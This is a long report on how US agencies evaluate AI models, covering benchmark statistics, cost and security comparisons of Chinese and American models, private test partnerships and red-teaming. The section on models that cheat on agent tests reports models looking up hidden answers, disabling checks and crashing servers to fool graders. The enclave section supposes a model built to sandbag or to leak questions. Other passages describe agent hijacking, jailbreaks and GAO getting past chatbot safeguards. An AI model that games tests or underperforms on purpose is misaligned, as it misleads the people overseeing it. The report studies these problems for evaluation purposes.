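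GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on one software test, SWE-bench Verified, and by 36 on the other, PortBench. This is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 had seen the public answers to SWE-bench Verified, because American models also score much lower on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench in the V4 Pro evaluation, almost exactly the pattern of the Chinese models, and Opus 4.8 drops by 26 points from one test to the other. PortBench may simply be harder, or it may measure a skill that the largest models have and smaller ones lack. The scores are good evidence that the public benchmark understates a real gap in ability.

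The Center downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings their developers recommended. It reached the American models through cloud services, and for the GLM-5.2 comparison it had their system-level safeguards switched off during the capability tests. To check that it hadn't accidentally impaired the Chinese models' performance, it reran tests for which the developers had already published scores. It reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

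Agents also need a token limit, since a model that can work for longer will usually solve more tasks. The Center gave each model the same agent software and a limit in weighted tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Output tokens count in full, each new input token counts 23%, and every input token counts another 2% each time the model reads it. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones, and processes 20 million in total by rereading its own record at every step uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens. That is within the limit of one million for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, but over the limit of half a million for SWE-bench Verified. The Center thinks that differences in token limits, instructions and agent software explain why its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

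### From test scores to a lag in months

To say that one model is eight months behind another, the Center first has to turn scores on many benchmarks into a single number. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The AI models take the place of students and the benchmark tasks take the place of exam questions. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

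Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. Neither can be observed directly, so the Center finds the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, giving equal weight to each of the five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. For V4 Pro it used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. This method can place models that were given different tests on the same scale, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

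The Center reports ability in points like those of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 had 1260 points, Opus 4.6 had 999, V4 Pro had 800 and GPT-5.4 mini had 749. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over V4 Pro means about 14 times the odds, so it has a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, and about a 12% chance if V4 Pro's chance is 1%. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 1,000 points to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction.

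The formula gives each model a single ability estimate, so it treats GPT-5.5's 14-fold advantage as the same on every task, but the actual gap varied. The two models tied at 96% on PUMaC, a set of competition mathematics problems, and were 34 points apart on PortBench. The ability estimate is best read as an average over the Center's mix of subjects. V4 Pro would probably look worse with more weight on hacking and software, and better with more weight on mathematics.

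Finally, the Center finds an older American model with about the same ability and counts the months between the two releases. It also fits trend lines to the best American and Chinese models over time, and these show a similar gap of roughly eight months.

The statistical error in the eight-month estimate is small. If GPT-5 scored close to V4 Pro's 800 points, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, the 95% interval on V4 Pro's ability, 28 points either way, equals about half a month. The choice of tests matters far more. V4 Pro's lag was two months on DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks and eight on the Center's. The Center's estimate of the lag for GLM-5.2 falls from six months to four if only the hacking tests are counted.

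Other estimates vary just as much. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3% in October. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested a lag of up to nine months. A gap of 3% and a lag of many months can both be true. On the three mathematics tests in the V4 Pro evaluation, for example, GPT-5.5 led by an average of only two points because both models were close to a perfect score. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the leading open-weight models have consistently trailed, but left open how large the gap is and whether it is closing.

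### How big a lead has to be

Suppose two models take a benchmark, each answering its own random draw of 300 independent questions, and one scores 70% and the other 64%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/300 + 0.64 × 0.36/300) ≈ 3.8 percentage points.

The 95% interval for the 6-point lead runs from about −1.5 to 13.5. Because it includes zero, the second model may well be the better one. With 1,200 questions each, the standard error halves to 1.9 points and the interval runs from about 2.2 to 9.8, so the first model is clearly ahead, though perhaps not by much.

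Both models usually answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. If the sample contains many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them barely changes. The standard error of the difference then depends on how often one model is right and the other wrong. Let n be the number of questions, b the number that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. The first model's lead is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

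With 300 shared questions and the same scores, b − c must be 18. If b is 30 and c is 12, the standard error is 2.1 points and the interval runs from about 1.8 to 10.2, so 300 questions are enough to rank the models. If b is 60 and c is 42, the models disagree much more often, the standard error rises to 3.3 points, and 300 questions are not enough. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the evaluator publishes only the two percentages.

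The Center's table gives a standard error for each score, so readers can check whether a gap between two models is larger than the measurement error. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are 2 points apart on PortBench, and the standard error of that difference is about 7, so the test can't rank them. The 19-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is more than three standard errors. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the Center found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

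NIST argues in NIST AI 800-3 that evaluators get more valid results when they explicitly choose a statistical model for their analysis. Even a bare percentage depends on assumptions, such as whether the questions are a sample from a larger set, and evaluators who specify a model have to choose which assumptions to make. The document's main distinction is between benchmark accuracy (on the test's own questions) and generalized accuracy (on the wider population of similar questions).

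Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have different standard errors, and using more computing to repeat the questions can bring only the first error close to zero. Suppose a model answers 300 questions k times each. It almost always gets some right and others wrong, and is inconsistent on the rest. Let B be the variance in its success rate across questions, and W the average variance between repeated attempts at the same question. The standard error is √(W/(300k)) for benchmark accuracy and √((B + W/k)/300) for generalized accuracy.

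For example, if a model averages 70% on 300 questions, with B = 0.15 and W = 0.06, one attempt at each question gives errors of 1.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.6 points for generalized accuracy. Ten attempts reduce the first to about 0.4 points but the second only to 2.3. Even a million attempts would leave the second above 2.2, because there are still only 300 questions. An agency that wants to know how a model would do on problems outside the test should therefore usually spend its money on writing new questions.

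NIST prefers to do this with a generalized linear mixed model, which builds on the same equation as the Center's ability scores. Analysts can use it to estimate how much question difficulty varies and to average the predicted success rate over the whole population of questions. But no statistical model can turn 300 questions into a random sample of real work if they were chosen because they were easy to grade.

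### Cost and security

In 2025, the Center cited price as one of its arguments against DeepSeek. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.

By the V4 Pro evaluation, the cost advantage had mostly shifted to DeepSeek. The Center excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Its pricing may also make it cheaper for long agent tasks, which reread a lot of stored input. DeepSeek charged 1.45 cents per million tokens for input that its servers had recently stored, while OpenAI charged 7.5 cents. At those prices, rereading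 20 million stored tokens would cost 29 cents with V4 Pro and $1.50 with GPT-5.4 mini.

This cost comparison counts only tasks that both models solved. Users also pay for failed attempts, so the Center's figures understate the cost of a model that often works for an hour without solving the task. The assessment of GLM-5.2 has no cost comparison.

The security findings have also changed. An agent hijacking attack hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, so that it works for the attacker instead of the user. In 2025, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports one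 of the rates behind the 12-fold average, with R1 trying to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests and American models in 4%. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM-5.2 did much better. The Center tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, which placed malicious text in emails, calendar events or documents, and none worked on the final test. It then used a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones.

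GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. The Center sent it 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as help with sabotage, and it refused most of them even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when the Center ran it as an agent for up to 300 turns on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The model seems to refuse based on how a request sounds, and an attacker can easily leave out the malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

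The Center pointed out that these results are only a lower bound on the possible misuse of an open-weight model. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines can train the refusals out of it. The House committee estimated that doing this to the model's successor would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Users have no reason, however, to remove a model's resistance to hijacking, because it protects them.

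The Center also measured political bias. In 2025 the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the Center asked in Chinese, but with 7% when it asked in English.

### Models that cheat on agent tests

All of these scores rest on the assumption that the model solved the task as its designers intended. In late 2025 the Center built a tool that searches the records of its past evaluations for exceptions. NIST defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. The definition applies whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

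Cheating took two forms. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't. On Cybench, some models searched the internet for the hidden flags and challenge walkthroughs. On SWE-bench Verified, some looked up or installed a later version of the software with the bug already fixed. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. Some models disabled the checks that would have failed their code. On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known vulnerability in a server, some flooded the server with traffic until it crashed, and the scoring program counted the crash as a success.

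The Center found successful cheating in 0.3% of the Cybench records, about the same share on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% on CVE-Bench. These are minimum figures, since the tool may have missed cases. A 4.8% cheating rate is too low to explain the main result of 2025, when Opus 4 scored 66.7% on CVE-Bench and V3.1 scored 36.7%. But it could easily reverse the order of Opus 4 and GPT-5, which were about one point apart.

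The distortion gets worse if some models cheat more than others. Suppose two models can each properly exploit 50 of 100 servers. One stops there, and the other crashes five more. The second scores 55% and looks like the better hacker, even though the first did what the evaluators wanted. An official who reads the 55% as skill at breaking in will overestimate the second model, although crashing a server is also a real form of attack.

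Other evaluators have found larger effects. NIST cites Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers online. Performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked the website hosting many of the answers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, and some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more often, so the problem is likely to grow.

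The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October 2026. The model carried out successful multistage attacks and violated the testers' instructions, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Z.ai, the model's developer, had expected something like this. When it ran ExploitBench itself, it gave the model access only to a short list of websites needed to install basic tools (*GLM-5.3*, 2026).

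The Center recommends using AI tools to help read the records of each run, closing loopholes in the tasks, and telling models plainly what they may not do. It also wants evaluators to agree on what each benchmark allows. If one laboratory permits web searches on Cybench and another forbids them, their scores for the same model aren't comparable, even without cheating.

### Objections to the comparisons

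The choice of tests can change the measured lag by half a year, so an obvious concern is that CAISI picked tests that Chinese models fail. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good answer for the overall ability score. But one chart in the report on V4 Pro shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks alongside only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged. The chart alone gives a worse impression of the model than the full results support.

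DeepSeek also chose which scores to publish, and it had a product to sell. The Center's selection is more trustworthy because the Center fixed it in advance and included tests that the developer could not prepare for. The drawback is that outsiders can't check PortBench. The Center promised in May 2026 to describe it in detail, but the GLM-5.2 assessment two months later gave only a short summary.

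The private tests also carry a risk that American companies, but not Chinese ones, could train on the questions. The Center runs the Chinese models on its own servers, so their developers never see the questions, but it sends the same questions to American models through commercial cloud services. There is no sign that an American company has trained on them, and the Center may have arrangements to prevent it.

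Test settings are another source of dispute. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower until the Center used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. The model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the assessment devoted to it and 24% in the joint American and British report on Kimi K3 later the same month, in which NIST gave Kimi K3 32%. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai combined everything the model had achieved across three versions of each task, which is more generous than scoring a single run, so its figure is not directly comparable with the Center's for the same benchmark.

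In its safeguard comparisons, the Center tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on and the Chinese models without any, so it was partly comparing a finished product with a bare model. The Center argues that this matches what users get, since a company that downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filter with it. That is true for people who host the model themselves, but it may not apply to customers of Z.ai's own online service, which the Center didn't test and acknowledged might behave differently.

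The last objection is that the Center belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. Announcing the 2025 report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." The scores support the first claim for the models of that time, but the second is a policy judgment that a benchmark can't settle. The Commerce Department gave readers a reason to doubt the measurements by announcing them together with its policy.

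The later reports give some reassurance about bias. In 2026 the Center found that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest American equivalent, that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, and that the lag had shrunk. None of these findings helps American companies sell models. But bias could still affect what the Center chooses to study, since it publishes no similar reports on the weaknesses of current American models.

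Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public benchmarks with the settings that the Center published. Outsiders can't repeat the tests of the American models, because the Center used a configuration that the companies don't sell.

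## Tests built with private partners

The Center built PortBench itself, but it is a small office and cannot write a private test for every danger it is supposed to look for. It has also brought in a company to write questions and a nonprofit to supply software, and another part of NIST is collecting test data from anyone who has something suitable. The arrangements differ in who does which work and who knows the confidential details.

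### A chemistry benchmark from Scale AI

Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers and governments, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem on October 28, 2026. The benchmark was the first result of a Collaborative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) from February 2025. A CRADA allows a federal agency and a private party to do research together. By law the agency can contribute staff and equipment but no money, so any financial return on Scale's work had to come from other sources.

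Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that government officials picked chemistry when the company asked which area of national security to start with. The Center and other government specialists then advised on the scope and question categories, according to Sehwag (2026) in *Introducing DualChem*. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management.

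Many older safety benchmarks consist of openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse from their wording alone. DualChem uses questions that an ordinary chemist might ask but whose answers could also help someone do harm. Scale wanted to know how well models answer these questions, whether they identify the risk, and whether identifying it changes what they do.

Scale tested more than 30 models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error of one score is about 2 percentage points, so the best models really are stronger than average on this material. But officials need the results for each question, because a model could reach 67% by correctly answering only the most harmless two-thirds.

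The models often recognized that a question was dual-use and then answered it anyway. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that refused all 600 questions would be useless to honest chemists. It is more worrying that the models didn't refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to, but told FedScoop that "we actually don't see this dependency." The models' ratings of how serious each case was matched the experts' only weakly.

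Scale published scores but withheld the questions. Sehwag gave the press a general example about how to synthesize a protein. Fenkell said it was essential that models had never seen the questions, because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. However, Scale presumably had to send the questions to closed models on their developers' servers, as the Center does with its own private tests. "Held out" here means that nobody can download the test, but developers may still have a copy.

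### What a person gains from the model

DualChem is mainly a knowledge benchmark, but Scale also ran a small uplift study. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and about 48% with one.

NIST's draft guide AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes these benchmarks as better suited to structured tasks with checkable answers than to evaluations that involve people. A newer NIST draft, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, covers uplift studies and is still open for comment.

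The DualChem figures show why one measure would not be enough. With a model's help, the participants scored about as well as the average model did alone, and well below the best models. If they had access to one of the best models and faced similar questions, their answers missed much of the information it could have provided. They may have asked the wrong things or rejected correct advice. An official who looked only at the 67% would overestimate how much these people could do with the model.

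An uplift figure also depends on what the comparison group may use. FedScoop defined uplift as help beyond what the person already knows. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), a team from Scale, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and two universities, instead compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. If the DualChem participants could have scored 44% with a search engine, the model would have added 4 points to what they could already do, not 16. Scale didn't say in its announcement what the unaided participants could look up, or how many people took part. Sehwag also spoke of the help a "novice" could get, but people with chemistry degrees aren't novices.

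The study by Zhang and colleagues used computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with a model were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Models working alone often outperformed novices who used them, much as in DualChem. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

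A trial in a physical laboratory had a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes 153 novices who, between June and August 2025, attempted a series of tasks based on laboratory work with viruses. Of those with a model, 5.2% (about four of 77) completed the whole series, against 6.6% (about five of 76) of those with only the internet. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to +6 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out that models nearly doubled the success rate. It is still good evidence that the novices couldn't do the laboratory work reliably with the models' help, despite the models' high benchmark scores.

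The two biology studies are compatible. Someone typing an answer can copy it from a model, but someone doing lab work also needs practice and may not notice a mistake until days later. An agency can therefore measure a large uplift or almost none, depending on the task it picks. NIST has complained more generally that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured."

Researchers outside government have proposed some common rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) starts from four questions that social scientists ask of any experiment: whether there were enough participants to detect an effect, whether the model caused it, whether the task measured the right ability, and whether the result would hold for other people and settings. It adds a principle on transparency and repeatability.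 *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews about problems of validity with 16 people who have experience of uplift studies. One problem is that AI changes quickly. A laboratory trial can take three months, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the organizers publish.

A benchmark can be rerun on every new model in an afternoon, so it is better than a trial for early warning. A sensible agency would use benchmarks to decide which models to test in a trial, then judge from the trial how serious the risk is. However, NIST's guides are voluntary, so developers can still choose whichever definition of uplift suits them.

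### Testing a secret model on secret questions

Suppose the government won't show any company its 200 test questions, which are close to classified material, and the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, won't give up control of the model's parameters. If the government sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer can read them. If the developer hands over the parameters, the government, or a thief who breaks into the government's network, can copy them.

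The Center signed a CRADA with the nonprofit OpenMined to work on this problem. In NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), dated March 27, the agency gave three reasons why a model, dataset or benchmark might have to stay confidential: intellectual property, data protection and national security. The partners plan to use OpenMined's open-source software, PySyft, and its successors. NIST didn't publish a protocol, but one established technique uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them. A test of Heron could go like this:

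1. Both sides agree on a short program that loads a model, asks it questions, marks the answers and outputs only the total score. They rehearse with a public model and some harmless questions.
2. They load the program into an enclave. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program it approved.
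3. The developer encrypts Heron so that only this enclave can unlock it, and the government does the same with its questions and answer key.
4. The program unlocks both inside the enclave and runs the test.
5. The program releases the result, "140 out of 200," and erases everything else.

Neither side has seen the other's secret, but both still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and their own review of the program. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, and a hidden line of code that the review missed could copy out the questions or the model.

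The output itself can leak information about the questions. A dishonest developer could build a version of Heron that encodes a message about them by deliberately getting a chosen number right. One score between 0 and 200 carries less than eight bits, about enough for a single letter, so the leak hardly matters if the developer gets one run. It would matter after thousands of runs, or if the program reported a result for every question.

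The government must also trust that the developer supplied the real Heron. The program can output a fingerprint of the model, but someone with access to the company's servers would have to confirm that the model customers get has the same fingerprint. Otherwise, the developer could submit a version trained to do badly on weapons questions. The developer must trust that the government's answer key is correct. If ten of the answers are wrong, Heron loses up to ten points out of 200, and the developer can't object because it can't see the questions.

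Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Center and UK AISI could correct their setup errors in the o1 test because they read the transcripts. Nobody would notice such errors in a test that releases only a total score. One compromise is to let the government read the full transcripts and give the developer only the score. The government already knows the questions, and Heron's answers reveal far less about its parameters than a copy of the model would. This is probably the better design for most tests of dangerous knowledge, though a developer may worry that an official could collect enough answers to train an imitation.

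Cryptographers have also developed methods that let two parties compute on encrypted data without trusting a special chip, but these are still far too slow for a large language model. A simpler option is for both parties to give their secrets to an organization they trust, a role NIST is trying to take on.

### Grading models on withheld data

NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on July 27, 2026. The Information Technology Laboratory runs it, separately from the Center. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tests check whether models that read both images and text can analyze images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tests don't involve weapons. The evaluation period began in August.

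An organization can propose a test by submitting an original dataset that others can't access, along with a task to perform on it. In return, it learns how leading models perform on its problem without building a testing system. In the early phases, NIST will choose among proposals based on how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects them to have (NIST, 2026). These criteria give officials a lot of discretion over what the program measures.

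A developer signs a participation agreement, adapts its model to NIST's programming interface and submits it. NIST tests the models in order of arrival, as capacity allows, using the same data and scoring rule for every model on a given task. It then publishes a leaderboard that gives each eligible model's name, the dataset, task, metric, score and a measure of uncertainty. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect the submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified material.

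Withheld data keeps memorized answers from inflating a score. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* points out that benchmark data can find its way into a training set by accident. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of a certain kind of problem. If it has memorized a fraction c of the test questions, its expected score is

c + (1 − c) × 0.60.

A model that would score 60% on a test it had never seen scores about 73% if it has memorized the answers to a third of the questions. A reader who sees 73% can't work out the original 60% without knowing what share was memorized, and often the developer doesn't know either. Withholding the test data is meant to keep that share at zero.

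Even with this protection, a developer can submit twenty slightly different versions of a model without seeing any questions and advertise the one that happens to score best, so NIST has to watch the number of submissions as well as the data. Entry is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can stay away, and the top model on the leaderboard is only the best of those that entered. NIST warns that with so few datasets, a good score on these tasks doesn't predict performance on others.

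The program is also still small, having launched with three tests and results from one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, toward hundreds of tasks and full automation, but has set no dates and says the pace depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. NIST intends to accept controlled unclassified data eventually, but classified questions about weapons would need a different system.

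### Tests for federal buyers

The Center can't order a developer to act on a bad score, but the government can decline to buy the product. On March 18, 2026, the Center signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for federal agencies. The memorandum concerns USAi, a platform where government employees can try AI models for chat, writing code and summarizing documents. GSA says officials can use it to find out which models suit their work before deciding what to buy.

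According to MeriTalk, the Center will select benchmarks for GSA, interpret the results and do hands-on testing. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also describes plans for guidelines on testing systems before agencies adopt them, and for tools to measure how well they work afterward.

Suppose an agency wants a model to summarize disability claims, and model A beats model B on public benchmarks. The agency tests both on 200 old claims that experienced staff have already summarized, and finds that A leaves out a key medical fact in 30 cases and B in 12, so B is the better purchase for that office. After adoption, the agency can keep checking a sample of new summaries, because a model update or a change in the claims could make the results worse.

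Government purchasing gives test results some force without a new law. It works best on companies that want federal customers, and it does nothing about models the government never planned to buy. The tests also mostly measure usefulness and security in office work, so a model could do well on all of them and still give effective advice on chemical weapons. NIST's announcement sets no minimum score, so each agency must decide how much weight to give a result.

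Once a score affects sales, developers have a reason to train for the test. An agency that reuses the same 200 claims every year will eventually measure how well vendors have prepared for those claims. Programs like AITE could help by withholding the data from vendors, though someone would still have to pay for new cases.

### When the test builder also sells to developers

Scale sells training data and evaluation services to the industry whose models it tested. Its announcement of DualChem appears on a page that also offers to match customers with experts and break through their "data bottleneck." In June 2025, four months after the agreement with the Center, Meta, which also builds models, bought a 49% stake in Scale.

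This could tempt Scale to go easy on a customer's model, or on Meta's. Scale could also use the same chemists to write test questions for the government and training material for a developer, which would raise the developer's score even if no question leaked. It also gains from making the problem look serious, because worried officials buy more tests. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in other subjects, to give the government testing capacity across all its agencies. There is no public evidence that Scale has done anything improper. Its main finding, that models recognize risky questions and answer them anyway, is unflattering to developers, which counts somewhat against leniency, but such a finding also helps sell more testing.

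Scale can cite several safeguards. Officials chose chemistry and helped set the scope, so the company couldn't simply pick a subject in which its customers do well. Experts reviewed the questions, and Scale kept them out of public view. Fenkell said the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

These measures are useful, but none of them deals with the central problem that Scale organized the writing of the questions, holds them, ran the models and reported the scores. Reviewers can catch a wrong answer, but they can't tell whether a colleague later wrote similar questions for a developer. Officials who interpret Scale's results still rely on Scale's measurements.

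The Center could check these measurements fairly cheaply by writing 100 chemistry questions that Scale never sees, matching them in difficulty to DualChem, and giving both sets to a few models. If most models scored about the same on both sets but one scored 67% on Scale's questions and 50% on the Center's, officials would have good reason to ask what that model's developer had bought from Scale. The government could also require Scale to disclose which of the tested developers are its customers, and bar DualChem's writers from producing chemistry training data for a year or two.

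OpenMined raises fewer concerns because it is a nonprofit and outsiders can inspect its open-source code. NIST also has no models to sell, so it presents AITE as a neutral third party. But a data provider may have its own interests. For example, a hospital company that contributes medical images might also be developing a model, and it had those images long before NIST did. NIST's rules are supposed to keep test data out of model training, but NIST would have trouble detecting a provider that broke them.

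The conflict would be worse if agencies started using benchmarks like DualChem to choose what to buy. Scale sells its own AI products to the government, including a platform called Donovan, so it would be grading its competitors. For purchasing decisions, the government should at least run the tests itself, even if a company wrote the questions.

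## Red-teaming by the public and by federal investigators

Benchmarks use questions written in advance, but a red team decides what to try next after seeing the last answer, so its results depend heavily on who is on the team and what instructions they have. In 2024 a nonprofit working with NIST openly recruited members of the public to attack AI products. In 2026 congressional investigators posed as ordinary customers and tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies.

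### Volunteers from the public

The forerunner of the 2024 exercise was a 2023 event at the hacker conference DEF CON, which Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized two linked events, which Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*.

The first event ran online in September and October 2024, as part of the pilot for a NIST program called Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled. The organizers particularly invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers and security researchers.

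The volunteers attacked three language models in three scenarios. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors or propose nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. They were told to produce as many violations as possible. Because these harms are mostly mild, it was safe to let hundreds of volunteers try, and judging the results didn't require a security clearance.

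The online event was also the qualifying round for an in-person exercise on October 24–26, held alongside the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS). The organizers picked the red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers, roughly the top 7%, and divided them into two teams. Owners of AI products applied to have them tested, and four took part. The teams tested office software with built-in generative AI, including tools that make videos from text or answer questions about a set of documents.

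The teams first used a testing interface to try to make the products misbehave in six categories of risk. They then assessed how useful those categories had been for their red-teaming. The exercise therefore also tested NIST AI 600-1, the agency's 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI and ways to reduce them. This assessment may have been the more original part of the event, because a government body rarely invites attackers to criticize its own framework.

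Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, don't name the products or the government partner at CAMLIS. They also don't report how many valid failures the teams found, or how judges decided whether a failure was valid. The missing criteria matter most, because people could disagree about even the mild scenarios. If the travel adviser sends someone to a museum on the one day it closes, that could be a factual error, a nonsensical plan, or an ordinary slip.

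Organizers can measure this problem by having two people judge the same reports. Suppose each judge reviews 100 reports and accepts 80. If they accepted reports at random, they would still agree on about 68 of them, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Agreement on 75 would be only slightly better than chance, and a published total of "80 valid failures" would mostly reflect who did the judging. Agreement on 95 would make the total fairly trustworthy.

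The organizers of these events argue that a company's own red team often knows too much about the product, looks for the harms on the company's list, and is made up of people who are too alike. Members of the public know how people will use a product and what would offend or mislead them. A public event also gives small companies a red team they might not otherwise have, and a public agency's involvement keeps developers from setting the whole agenda. The organizers think most countries or regions that develop AI could copy this approach.

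All of this is plausible, but the organizers offer little evidence for their central claim that a diverse public team finds what company staff miss. To show that, they would need to give the same product to both kinds of team and compare the findings. Choosing the CAMLIS teams by score may also have made them less diverse, since people who excel at tricking chatbots may have a lot in common. However, the organizers say the finalists came from a broad range of backgrounds and disciplines.

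In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's media regulator ran a third exercise, which tested language models for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Its result was more tangible, since the organizers report that it provided useful data for building benchmarks. Turning the failures that volunteers find into test questions for later models is probably the best use of a large public event.

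### Federal investigators as customers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress, so testing commercial chatbots was unusual for it. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked how people could use such products to threaten national security and cause economic harm. GAO answered in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated October 16 and released on November 18.

After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It identified the four most-used AI platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. Investigators tested each platform only once, for a total of four tests, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO labeled the platforms A to D and didn't reveal which was which.

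*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), an essay by a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, describes more of the procedure. The investigators used individual accounts and posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts based on material from NIST, the research organization MITRE and academic studies, and these failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised in response to each platform's answers. They were to stop when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

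All four platforms produced information that GAO judged usable for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. All four suggested a method and a location, and three suggested a time. Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO got past the safeguards on all four with what it described as common techniques.

Some of the companies' reactions came too late to matter. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error.

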